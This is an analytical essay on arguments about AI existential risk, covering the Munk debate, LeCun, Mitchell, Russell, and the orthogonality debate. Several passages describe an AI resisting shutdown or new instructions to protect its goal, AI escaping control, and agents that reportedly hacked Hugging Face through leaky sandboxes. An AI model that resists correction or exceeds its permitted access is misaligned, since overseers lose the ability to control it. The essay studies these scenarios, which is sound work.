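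An extrapolation with a stated reason can still be wrong, but other people can check the reason. Jeremy Gillen, who writes about alignment, once told an audience that LLMs were just simulators and so unlikely to become misaligned agents. He argued that a small amount of further training wouldn't change them much, so developers could probably use them to build superhuman helpers safely. He now thinks this was wrong and partly blames "trying too hard to update on the current top-performing technology". The weak step is easy to find because he stated it. If making a helper superhuman takes a lot of further training, his reason for expecting it to be safe no longer applies by about the time it becomes superhuman.

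### Using the present against the supposition

There is also a respectable way to argue from a flaw in today's systems that never says the imagined system would share it:

1. A system with capability C could not have property X.
2. Today's systems have X.
3. So this line of development will not reach C.

This argument uses modus tollens, the rule that if A implies B, and B is false, then A is false. For example, a system fit to run a company would not make up its sales figures, and LLMs make up figures, so LLMs will not lead to such a system.

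The argument is a way of rejecting the capability premise. Lines 1 and 2 prove only that today's systems lack C, which everyone in the debate has usually granted already. To reach line 3, the skeptic must also assume that systems of this kind will still have X however much developers improve them. Line 1 may be false too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even the most capable AI systems to fail sometimes at tasks that look obvious, so an odd mistake may be compatible with a great deal of ability.

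Worriers use the same form of argument. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an online essay, describes the view that nobody can have "a genius engineer who isn't also a genius schemer". On that view, if LLMs don't scheme, they will never be genius engineers, and their good behavior is no reason to expect the same from systems that are. When GPT-4 was the leading model, some worriers drew this conclusion and expected that LLMs of any size would make no great scientific discoveries on their own.

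That forecast now looks doubtful. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers. Someone who still holds the genius-schemer view could reply that Claude does scheme, that its developers have changed it too much for the forecast to apply, or that a proof found with a human expert is the wrong kind of achievement to count against the forecast.

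The argument also depends on general intelligence being all or nothing. If it comes in degrees, line 1 weakens from "could not have X" to "would probably have less of X", and the argument no longer supports a firm conclusion about a whole line of development.

A skeptic contradicts himself if one of his arguments assumes that AGI would lack a property of today's systems and another assumes that AGI would have it. For example, he can't consistently argue both that LLMs will never become AGI because they make things up and that AGI would be harmless because it would make things up.

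### The mechanism test

Extrapolation is sound when whatever produces a property in today's systems would still produce it in more capable ones. This test is a practical substitute for Goodman's cotenability because people can sometimes collect evidence about what causes a property, instead of having to judge directly whether a fact would still be true.

Let X be the property, C the supposed capability, and M the mechanism that produces X in present systems. Then:

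P(X | C) = P(M | C) × P(X | M, C) + P(not-M | C) × P(X | not-M, C)

The first product covers cases in which a system has C and the mechanism still operates. The second covers cases in which the mechanism no longer operates but the system has X for some other reason. The formula is true of any X, M and C, so it supplies no evidence. It is useful because using it requires three separate estimates.

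Suppose somebody gives M a 60% chance of surviving. She thinks X would be 90% likely if M survived and 20% likely if it didn't. Then:

P(X | C) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62

This calculation doesn't use the share of present systems that have X, so the answer would still be 62% if that share were 99%. A high share can support the argument indirectly, because if very different systems all have X, they probably have M in common, and M may be hard to lose. But getting from 99% to any figure for a system with C requires an argument about M.

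P(M | C) is probably the easiest estimate to get wrong, because people substitute the chance that M will still be around. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on why alignment may be technically hard, predicts a large change of method that leads to "brain-like AGI". Someone who accepts this prediction can believe both that companies will train LLMs for decades and that the first AGI will not be an LLM. Her P(M | C) should be low for a property that comes from LLM training.

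An improvement can also cause a mechanism to fail. The philosopher Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, describes an irrigation project that allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year. At first nearly everyone gained, including laborers without much land. But growing two crops required fast harvesting, so landowners began renting combine harvesters. Wages fell, and landowners had less reason to hold the feasts and pay the bonuses they had used to secure workers. Even an economist who perfectly understood how the village worked before the project would have made poor predictions about how it worked afterward.

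### Three properties

**Running on hardware.** A program does nothing until a physical machine executes it. This mechanism holds however capable the program becomes, so P(M | C) and P(X | M, C) are both practically 1. A skeptic can therefore assume that any hypothetical AI runs on hardware, but not that it runs on hardware we can switch off. Whether we can switch it off depends on where the system runs, whether it can copy itself elsewhere, and who controls the building.

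**Making factual errors.** Here the answer depends on how broadly X is defined. If X is "makes some errors", future systems will almost certainly have it too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that no finite system could achieve every goal in every environment, and that AI should fail in unfamiliar places because its methods are unlike ours. They cite research by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues on doctored pictures that look normal to people but fool image-recognition programs. The programs were responding consistently to features that people cannot see. Humans have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, but people don't take these as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

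If X is "makes errors as often as this year's chatbots", part of the cause is whatever those chatbots still do badly, and a much more capable system would have lost many of those weaknesses. A skeptic who argues that an advanced AI would be too unreliable to be dangerous needs something close to this second version. The first version supports only the claim that the AI would have blind spots, and it could still be dangerous with them, as human opponents with blind spots have been when they won wars.

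**Following instructions** is the hardest of the three. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd writes that today's models obey because developers train them to, and because developers would probably not deploy a model that often ignored its users. He expects developers to keep doing this, perhaps more than now, since it lets them control what they build. P(M | C) is therefore fairly high, at least if AGI comes from something like today's methods.

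P(X | M, C) is more doubtful. Training that makes a chatbot obedient could make a very capable system resist its users. Herd describes a system whose strongest goal is to carry out the last instruction it received, which was to fetch coffee. A new instruction would stop the coffee from arriving, so the system has a reason to prevent anyone from giving one. A chatbot with the same goal can't stop its user from typing. Herd suggests making the next instruction the top priority, but notices that this gives the system a reason to avoid being shut down, so he adds a further standing order to prevent that. He also expects useful AGI to have memory. A system that can reason about what its goals mean and remember its conclusions may end up with different goals from those its developers trained.

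So two people can agree about M and still disagree widely about X. Suppose both put P(M | C) at 0.9 and P(X | not-M, C) at 0.2. If one puts P(X | M, C) at 0.9 and the other puts it at 0.4, she gets 0.83 for P(X | C) and he gets 0.38. They would waste their time arguing about whether companies will keep training AI to obey. The essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* proposes studying whether instruction-following carries over to new situations by testing inputs where a failure would do no harm. It treats what it would take "to go the rest of the way" as a key open question, which is a question about P(X | M, C).

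### "But present evidence is all we have"

A skeptic may object that the test favors speculation. Researchers can examine LLMs, while the imagined planner is a guess, so the burden of proof should fall on whoever says the planner would differ from them.

This objection has some force. All evidence comes from the past or the present, including every estimate that goes into the formula, and a worrier who dismisses what LLMs do still needs some basis for her own picture of AGI. But the objection supports using present evidence about mechanisms just as much as it supports copying properties from today's systems to future ones. To favor copying, the skeptic needs what Steel calls simple induction, the rule of assuming that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to think it doesn't. Trott notes that this rule, oddly, gives the most freedom to extrapolate to people who know very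 little about either case, because they will know of few differences between them.

Steel also describes the opposite difficulty, the extrapolator's circle. It seems we must already know how the target works to know that a stand-in resembles it in the ways that matter, and then we wouldn't need the stand-in. He proposes comparing the two only at the stages where a difference is likely and would matter. For example, aflatoxins, a group of mold toxins, cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. They could not ethically feed the toxins to people to learn which animal humans resemble, so they compared how the three species break them down. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice detoxified the products extremely effectively, while rats and humans did not, so the rat was the better guide.

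The method works less well for AI, because the researchers had human cells to examine, whereas no part of a superintelligence is available to study. We can still study some links in the chain now, such as how developers train models, what customers pay for, and how a property has changed between weaker and stronger models.

### Reasoning about intelligence in general

*Reason About Intelligence, Not AI*, an online post, argues that most questions about superintelligent AI are really about superintelligence of any kind. It proposes corporations and nation states as a different stand-in, since they are biological examples that have existed for a long time. When an individual takes on a major corporation in court, a large, well-paid legal team faces a small, poor one, and the individual almost always loses. The post likens this to a dispute between humans and a superintelligent AI.

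The worrier's conditional is about what happens when one party is far more capable than another. The proposal's advantage is that a corporation in court is a better example of this than a chatbot that obeys its user. But the proposal assumes that the relevant properties come from intelligence itself. The post concedes that AI is easier to improve, faster to copy and needs different resources, but says that anyone who thinks such differences matter should justify this topic by topic. This is still simple induction, only from a different starting point.

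In the lawsuit example, the corporation wins because it can pay for more lawyers, so M may be money. If so, the example is little evidence about an AI that is clever but poor. One commenter on the post wrote that, taken as a whole, such organizations are "substantially stupider than individual humans in many important ways". Another observed that a corporation consists of people and so has many human values from the start. On that view, aligning a corporation should be much easier than aligning a superintelligent AI, and our record with corporations is a bad sign.

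The word "intelligence" can also hide the lack of a mechanism. *The Futility of Intelligence* replaces it with "magic" in sentences such as "Superhuman intelligence is able to use the internet to gain physical manipulators", and asks whether the reader has lost any information. The same substitution works on a skeptic's claim that a superintelligence would be too intelligent to do anything terrible.

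Humans, the only general intelligence we know well, are the other obvious stand-in for future AI, but the conclusion depends heavily on which facts about them we choose. People worried about AI point out that humans plot, deceive and fight over small differences in values. A skeptic can reply that humans also tend to care about each other and have not destroyed the world. Both descriptions are accurate. If people deceive because deception helps with almost any goal, a capable AI with its own goals might deceive too. But if people care about each other because they evolved in small groups that depended on cooperation, an AI would need some other reason to care, which its training might or might not provide.

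## Where do skeptics suppose an advanced system and then describe a present one?

At a public Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, four scientists debated the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio argued for it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The motion set no date and named no type of AI, so the speakers could have asked what would happen if the research succeeded. In *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes* (2023), Steven Byrnes complained that all four speakers and the moderator kept changing the subject to how soon dangerous AI would arrive and whether LLMs would lead to it. Byrnes worries about AI risk himself, but he also criticized his own side, writing that Bengio came close to conceding that AI is worth worrying about only if the dangerous kind is less than twenty years away.

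Rudyard Griffiths (2023) interviewed the speakers just before the debate, so we have the skeptics' arguments in their own words.

### "We could switch it off"

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave Griffiths a fuller version of this argument than the slogan suggests:

1. Nobody will turn on a machine one day and find that it is superintelligent. People will first build systems considerably less intelligent than humans.
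2. Those systems will run in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside, where people can turn them off.
3. People will then make them smarter little by little, and won't build them if they turn out to be impossible to make safe.

The first two steps need only a weak system, but the third needs a strong one. Someone who inferred "we could turn off strong systems" directly from "we can turn off weak ones" would be carrying over a property that depends on capability. LeCun at least gives a reason for this extrapolation, which is that capability will increase gradually. That presumably gives engineers time to find each fault while the system is still weak.

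The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the best-known reply to the slogan "we can always just switch it off" in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), where he calls the slogan perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. He answers that a superintelligent machine would already have thought of being switched off and taken steps to prevent it. It would do so even without a desire to stay alive, because it would know that it can't achieve its objective, whatever that is, once it is off. Russell says we could no more switch it off than we could beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, just by putting stones on the right squares.

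This comparison works against anyone who supposes a superintelligence and then imagines switching it off like a laptop. AlphaGo is unbeatable at Go, but anyone in its data center could still have unplugged it, because it knew about nothing else. For Russell's argument to hold, his machine must understand the switch, which follows from calling it superintelligent, and must also have some means of protecting it, which depends partly on what people have connected it to. LeCun's sandbox is therefore the best defense of the off switch, because it limits those connections.

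In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing the attack. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done exactly what they were asked to do, that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents are "totally preventable". He may well be right, and he could add that a gradual approach is meant to find such leaks while agents are still fairly weak. But in the second step of his argument he predicted that developers would keep their systems contained, and a leading developer has failed to contain a system much weaker than the future ones his argument has to cover.

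LeCun also told Griffiths that it was hard enough to get the best current system to run for an hour without crashing, so AI wouldn't be taking over the world, "at least not anytime soon". That qualification makes this a claim about timing, not about what a stronger system would be like. He was also talking about 2023, and the time horizons METR measures have since grown to several hours.

### "It has no goals"

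Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Griffiths that she couldn't possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years, but that today's systems "have no agency of their own" and no desires. Because they are tools, she said, people should talk about how humans use them harmfully. She also saw no sign that AI would become autonomous enough to replace people "in any near future".

Mitchell rejects the capability premise for the near future and declines to guess about the distant future. The motion also covered the long period in between. Her only evidence about that period is that the systems of 2023 had no desires, which developers could deliberately change.

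Cal Newport writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, a skeptical essay from around September 2026, that millions of software developers use LLM-powered agents every day. Mitchell's statement is out of date if "agency" means working toward a goal over many steps, but it may still be true if agency means choosing one's own ends. LeCun's remark that the agents did as they were asked supports the statement in that second sense. But Russell's argument about the off switch requires only that somebody has assigned the system a goal.

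LeCun's argument about goals is better because it is about an AI smarter than people throughout. He told Griffiths that humans seek dominance because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy, whereas orangutans, which did not, have no such desire. He expects people to build superhuman machines without it. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* describes a post in which he adds that intelligence and dominance are different things, and that even among humans the smartest are not the ones in charge. Russell also supposes an advanced system when he replies that self-preservation would arise anyway, as a subgoal of almost any objective. They disagree about how a very capable machine would pursue a goal, and neither uses a chatbot as evidence.

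### The house cat

In February 2024 LeCun said that a cat can remember, understand the physical world, plan complex actions and reason to some extent, all much better than the biggest LLMs. According to Observer's *Meta's A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter* (2024), he considered the fear of powerful AI largely imaginary because current AI was nowhere near human level, or even cat level, though he was certain that AGI would arrive eventually. As reported, his argument makes the same mistake as the reply about the restaurant, because he responds to a fear of powerful AI by comparing a cat with the AI of 2024.

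LeCun made a more careful version of the argument that May, after a departing OpenAI researcher wrote about the urgent need to control AI much smarter than humans. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* quotes his reply that researchers should first have at least a faint idea of how to build something cleverer than a cat. He was objecting to the urgency, rejecting the premise that such AI is close and adding that work on controlling it can't usefully start yet.

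*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* reproduces a passage in which LeCun defends the second claim by comparing worrying today about the alignment of superhuman AI to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. It is hard to see what a safety engineer could have done about turbojets then. Russell's counterexample is an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody knows how long a solution would take. But LeCun's complaint is that AI researchers don't know what they are working on. People preparing for an asteroid would know, because astronomers can see it and calculate its path.

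I think the weaker part of the turbojet comparison is LeCun's account of what happens once there is a design. He expects engineers to refine AI step by step, as they did with cars and airplanes, and says that getting it slightly wrong may hurt some people but "will not wipe out humanity". Engineers can learn from a plane crash because the wreck doesn't interfere with the investigation. The dispute is over whether a failed AI that was smarter than its engineers would be as passive.

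Some items on LeCun's list of what cats have and AI lacks have held up better than others. Claude's part in the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams reported, makes it hard to say that AI can't reason. LeCun himself now makes exceptions, calling LLMs superhuman at translation and some coding, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Breaking into a company's computers takes some planning. Several chatbots now keep notes from one conversation to the next, though a cat's memory is surely richer. His point about the physical world has held up best, and his new company, AMI Labs, is working on that problem.

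Even if cats are still better than AI at some things, that is not very reassuring. Russell notes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, which has helped them little. An AI could likewise know less about furniture than a cat does and still do great damage through computers.

LeCun used the same form of argument in Seoul on October 12, 2026. The Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) describes him dismissing fears that AI could escape human control. He said current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had raised those fears when arguing about how fast to develop AI further, so a fact about current AI doesn't answer them. He also said AI will advance gradually across many fields, so no superhuman AI will appear suddenly. That argument does address future systems, and he made it in 2023 too.

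LeCun's calm depends heavily on his view that larger LLMs won't reach human-level intelligence. He told Griffiths that he doesn't believe they will, but that if they did, they would be "intrinsically unsafe". Somebody who accepts all of LeCun's conditionals but expects LLMs to reach that level should therefore be worried. He bet that LLMs would disappear within five years, by mid-2028, and be replaced by something more controllable. In April 2026, according to Brown University (2026), he was still arguing against an industry that had staked hundreds of billions on LLMs reaching human level.

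### "It would know what we want"

Listeners to the 2023 debate recalled Mitchell arguing that a sufficiently intelligent AI would know what we want. She had argued this more fully in an earlier Munk podcast against Russell. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* recounts her saying that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we really mean by an incomplete instruction, and that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have.

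In an opinion piece, Mitchell (2019) mocked the idea of an AI that is superintelligent "yet strangely mechanical". She argued that true intelligence includes understanding what people mean, so a truly intelligent AI wouldn't carry out an order in some disastrous way. Her whole argument concerns an advanced system, so she hasn't slipped back to describing a present one. She accuses people who worry about such disasters of doing that.

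Her argument has a different problem. Byrnes points out that "common sense" covers both facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and norms, such as that it is bad to murder your friend and take his things. High-functioning sociopaths know the norms but don't care about them, and an AI might similarly know what we want without wanting it. Russell gives a similar reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks a program couldn't be smart enough to subvert society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell says it might understand them very well, but they would be "none of its concern".

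Mitchell's best defense is that the two kinds of common sense may be hard to separate. *Why AI is harder than we think*, which discusses her paper of that name, quotes her view that human intelligence seems to be "a strongly integrated system" of emotions, desires, a sense of self and an understanding of the world. If these parts depend on each other, a machine might not get superhuman understanding without something like human concerns. Mitchell is extrapolating from humans here, but she gives a reason for it. Sociopaths are only a partial counterexample, since they have most of the other parts of the system.

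Recent AI offers some evidence on both sides. Chatbots handle vague instructions well, as Mitchell would expect of increasingly intelligent machines. But AI has become good enough to help settle a famous problem in mathematics, and if Mitchell is still right that AI has no desires, at least some kinds of high ability don't require them.

### Harm now and harm later

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2021), in *The AI we should fear is already here*, begins with the fear that a superintelligence will run amok. He replies that almost all progress in AI has been on narrow tasks and involves nothing "close to true reasoning". He argues that narrow AI is nonetheless already displacing workers, helping China watch the Uyghurs, influencing bail and sentencing decisions, and warping public debate. He concludes that we should recognize these costs "and stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

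Acemoglu's argument begins and ends with superintelligence, but the middle is about present AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, Scott Alexander summarizes it as the claim that AI is dangerous now, so it can't be dangerous later. He compares this to saying that climate change is already causing hurricanes and wildfires, so nobody needs to worry about famine in 2100. The present harms Acemoglu describes don't show that superintelligence would be harmless. Alexander also doubts the harm Acemoglu calls the most ominous, AI's effect on jobs. Acemoglu's own study found that firms adopting AI hired fewer people for non-AI jobs, but it found no discernible effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries.

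One of Alexander's readers, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, objected to the comparison because climate change today leads to more climate change later, but narrow AI need not lead to superintelligence. Alexander replied that learning programs were steadily becoming more general, and pointed to AlphaZero, which learned Go and then became world champion at chess and shogi. The reader has a fair point about the analogy, but it is a reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive, and Acemoglu's list of present harms doesn't add to that reason.

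A better defense is that Acemoglu was writing about priorities, since attention is limited. Mitchell similarly argued in the Munk Debate that talk of existential risk distracts from misinformation and bias. Byrnes answered that by this logic climate change is a distraction from obesity. One of his readers reasonably replied that a government can waste money on the wrong problem. Byrnes agreed that people have to choose, but said the choice depends on how likely the later harm is. A 10% chance that out-of-control AI kills 8 billion people means 800 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance means 8. Present harms could easily deserve priority in the second case and probably not in the first, but we can't learn which case we are in from a list of present harms.

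In 2021, Acemoglu allowed that AI might create enough new demand for labor if it were "truly spectacular", but answered that it wasn't even good at understanding language. He has since changed his mind about what AI can do. In August 2026 he told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same*, that you must "have your head in the sand" to think AI is a stochastic parrot, a program that produces plausible words without understanding. He praised its work on mathematical proofs, though he said it still needs a lot of babysitting. He still worries about mass joblessness, but he now needs a different reply to the argument that a spectacular AI might create enough demand for labor.

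### Skeptics who say nobody can build it

A skeptic who thinks superintelligence is impossible or very remote doesn't have to say what it would be like, but should be judged on whether he sticks to that position.

Walid Saba, in *How Did Scientists Succumb to Aunt Edna?*, a post written after the release of GPT-4, doesn't quite manage it. His argument about an entity E goes roughly as follows:

1. To cause harm deliberately, E needs a plan made up of subgoals.
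2. Before moving on from one subgoal, E must know that it has achieved it.
3. To know that, E must be able to tell what has become true.
4. E cannot tell what is true and what is not.
5. So E cannot cause harm deliberately.

The first three lines are about any entity that makes plans. The fourth depends on Saba's account of LLMs, which he regards as statistical summaries of text. If E is an LLM throughout, the conclusion is only about LLMs. Reading E as a superintelligence throughout makes the fourth line contradict Saba's own claim that a superintelligent entity must have mental states that represent knowledge, belief and truth. Yet he concludes that "any talk of the existential threat of Superintelligent AI is silly".

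His argument makes more sense as a case that LLMs will never become superintelligent. He says that their faults come from their design and don't depend on scale, and that we are "light years" from a dangerous superintelligence. That position is consistent, but it supports only the claim that such a system is far off. Later events have also weakened his argument about plans. The agents that hacked Hugging Face had to adjust to whether each step had worked, so either LLM-based agents can tell what is true in the sense that planning requires, or planning doesn't require that ability.

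Newport is more consistent. He writes that we have no idea how to create superintelligent machines, that we don't know whether they are possible, and that if they are, we are "many, many key technical innovations" away. He dismisses as an old futurist trope the idea that LLMs will program much better successors. He never says that a superintelligence would be safe because chatbots are harmless. The harms he expects come from reckless companies using present technology, and he compares the Hugging Face experiments to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the interstate.

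Newport's title goes further than his argument, since "we don't even know if they're possible" is a poor reason to call something a fairy tale. His claim about how far away superintelligence is can also be challenged. One reader replied that leading models couldn't score above 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard test of reasoning without language, in early 2026, but had completely solved it by September. Another reader tried to support Newport by proving superintelligence impossible, but the proof relied partly on defining it as a machine that never makes mistakes. Russell mentions a similar argument, that intelligence can't be infinite. Neither argument addresses the worry about superintelligence, which doesn't depend on machines being infallible or infinitely intelligent.

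Newport's larger omission is the systems between today's agents and a superintelligence. Having rejected superintelligence, he predicts "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the companies carry on as they are. But they are trying to build stronger systems, which could be far more capable than the ones that hacked Hugging Face and still fall well short of superintelligence. A third reader argued that large swarms of near-future agents could cause immense harm just by exploiting small security flaws, including in banking and communications, faster than people can fix them.

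## Where do worriers give the same system two levels of ability?

Melanie Mitchell accused worriers of a premise shift when she mocked the idea of a superintelligence that is strangely mechanical. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) make the fullest academic version of this charge in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They write out what they take to be the standard argument for existential risk and argue that the word "intelligence" changes meaning halfway through.

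### One word in two premises

They reconstruct the argument like this:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated in 2012. According to this thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any goal, so a brilliant machine could care only about making paperclips. Worriers need a premise like this because a superintelligence that was bound to be good would presumably not be a threat.

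Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, of the kind humans have but at a higher level. The second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. A chess program has some of this, and however good it gets, its goal is still to win at chess. If the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow, as in the fallacy of four terms.

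The obvious way to repair the argument is to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, and Müller and Cannon try both meanings. They first take both premises to be about general intelligence. Humans can reflect on their goals, and someone raised to count grains of sand could come to wonder why and stop. A mind that far exceeded ours should be able to do the same. To save the orthogonality thesis, a worrier would have to say that such a mind couldn't or wouldn't reflect on its goals, would never revise them, or would revise them without acting on the result. Müller and Cannon answer that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

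Suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo is superhuman at Go and threatens nobody, since it has no information about anything beyond the board. Worriers imagine a chess computer that realizes it would win more often if it had more electricity and nobody could turn it off, and then considers killing everyone. But this computer is reasoning about its situation outside the game, which Müller and Cannon regard as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out which battles matter and may lose one on purpose to win the war. They see no reason why a machine that can think like the general would not also ask whether chess is worth it.

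Müller and Cannon illustrate the two levels of ability with an imaginary system called "AlphaGo+++". In the worriers' story, it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and work out that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it apparently can't think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this limit on its thinking arbitrary. They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence, though they accept that purely instrumental AI could do enormous damage if people design or use it badly.

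### What a paperclip maximizer could think about

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), where he denied that instrumental and general intelligence are two different kinds. He argues that all reasoning serves some goal, and that even the chess computer that surveys its situation is still looking for ways to win. He concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

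He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals and would act on whatever goals it ended up with. He leaves open how often it would think about its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake, but he expects it to change them rarely. Suppose an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible asks whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would judge that by the number of paperclips, the only standard it has. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch.

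Häggström allows some exceptions. In one, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt the ecosystem goal. If the maximizer refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, its captor will make a hundred quadrillion paperclips and look after them. The maximizer rewrites its goal at once, because that will lead to more paperclips.

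Häggström says that AlphaGo+++ could consider all the thoughts it supposedly can't have, but wouldn't conclude that they were all true. Greater intelligence also makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "better for winning at Go", then keeping a promise is no better than breaking it, other things being equal, and a superintelligence would see that.

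Häggström acknowledges that this answer works only if "better" has no meaning apart from an agent's own goals. Suppose that there are moral facts, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and that knowing them would compel it to act on them. Then the maximizer would stop maximizing paperclips. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Philosophers dispute all three parts, and he needs only one of them to be false.

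The dispute is therefore about the second premise, read as a claim about minds that can think about anything we can. Even the Tall Order might not save us, because if morality demands as much pleasure as possible, a moral superintelligence might convert our brains into something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

Häggström seems to have the better argument on whether worriers change the level of ability. He can grant the AI every ability that Müller and Cannon ask for and still explain why it would keep its goal. But he assumes that the AI starts with one clear final goal. When a biologist asked him why a paperclip maximizer couldn't rise above its goal, he answered that an AI that did so had never really been a paperclip maximizer. He concedes that this is a bit circular. Humans don't obviously have such a goal. We have many conflicting desires, and reflection can change how much each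 one matters to us.

An advanced AI could be more like us or more like the maximizer, depending on how people build it, and neither paper can settle which it would be. Häggström also reports a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, who writes about AI risk, that reflection might lead AIs toward a limited number of stable goals. Developers would then have to start an AI near a stable goal that people could accept.

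### "Too clever to be that stupid"

The psychologist Steven Pinker has popularized a simpler version of the charge. He argues that an AI that wrecked the world to make paperclips would have to be brilliant at engineering and hopeless at understanding a request.

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had said much the same in 2006, in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In Yudkowsky's example, developers train a neural network to recognize smiling human faces and give an AI the goal of producing whatever the network recognizes. The AI behaves well while it is weak, but once it is powerful enough, it covers the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, which the network also recognizes as smiling human faces. Hibbard objected that this AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

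Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, sides with Hibbard and calls the whole class of scenarios "logically incoherent". His title refers to an AI that sets out to make people happy and concludes that it should put them all on a drip, whether they like it or not. He argues roughly as follows:

1. A very intelligent AI would know that its own reasoning can go wrong, since its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be off, and it has to cut its searches short.
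2. If its programmers told it that the drip was not what they meant, it would have excellent evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong.
3. In the scenarios, it goes ahead anyway, as if its conclusions could not be mistaken.
4. No coherent superintelligence could know that it was fallible and behave like this.

He expects such an AI to notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself to weigh many loose constraints at once, as he thinks human minds do.

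The usual reply is the one Byrnes gave to Mitchell, that an AI can know what we want without wanting it. As *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out, it may even pursue an outcome that it correctly predicts humans would disapprove of. If so, the programmers who protest about the drip are telling the AI something it already knew, and it has made no error of reasoning for them to correct. Yudkowsky's AI can likewise tell a smiley from a face, but the neural network that defines its goal can't, and the AI pursues what the network accepts.

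Yudkowsky's story gives the AI two levels of ability at different times. The developers fix its goal while it is weak, and by the time the AI is clever enough to see their mistake, it has no reason to correct it. This is not a premise shift, because Yudkowsky announces the change when he writes that the AI "appears to work fine during development".

The reply does not rescue every version of the scenario, however:

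| What the AI aims at | What goes wrong | Does the reply rescue it? |
|---|---|---|
| Smiles, which its developers used as a stand-in for happiness | It knows they meant happiness but pursues smiles | Yes |
| Pleasant sensations in human brains | It knows people would hate the drip, but their wishes are not part of its goal | Yes |
| Whatever its makers mean by their orders | It badly misunderstands an order | No, because a superintelligence would understand |
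| Something close to what its makers mean, because training slightly missed | It understands the order and pursues the other thing | Yes, if training can miss in a way that matters |

Loosemore's charge holds for the version in the third row, and some worriers have written as if they had that version in mind. He quotes an FAQ from Yudkowsky's institute about a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence towards humanity", which may find it easier to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars than to build them a utopia. If the design had succeeded, the machine would care that nobody wants to live in a jar. The FAQ's example works only if "benevolence" means much less than it usually does.

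Loosemore also quotes a passage that the FAQ's author and a colleague wrote elsewhere about a powerful genie that "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values". The description is consistent if "recognizes" means "acts on", but if it means "understands", the genie can reshape the world and yet can't follow an ordinary conversation.

Loosemore's best suggestion is to make checking part of the goal, so that the AI must compare its plans with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had already considered this and worried that an AI meant to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore asks why an AI instructed to ask first would rewire them before asking. The answer depends on whether the developers managed to give it the aim of asking honestly or only the aim of hearing "yes". The dispute has then moved from what a superintelligence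 would understand to what its developers can get it to want.

### From "could" to "would"

As Bostrom words it, the orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and goals "could in principle" combine in more or less any way. Critics complain that worriers defend this modest claim and then argue as if it meant that a superintelligence would probably have bad goals.

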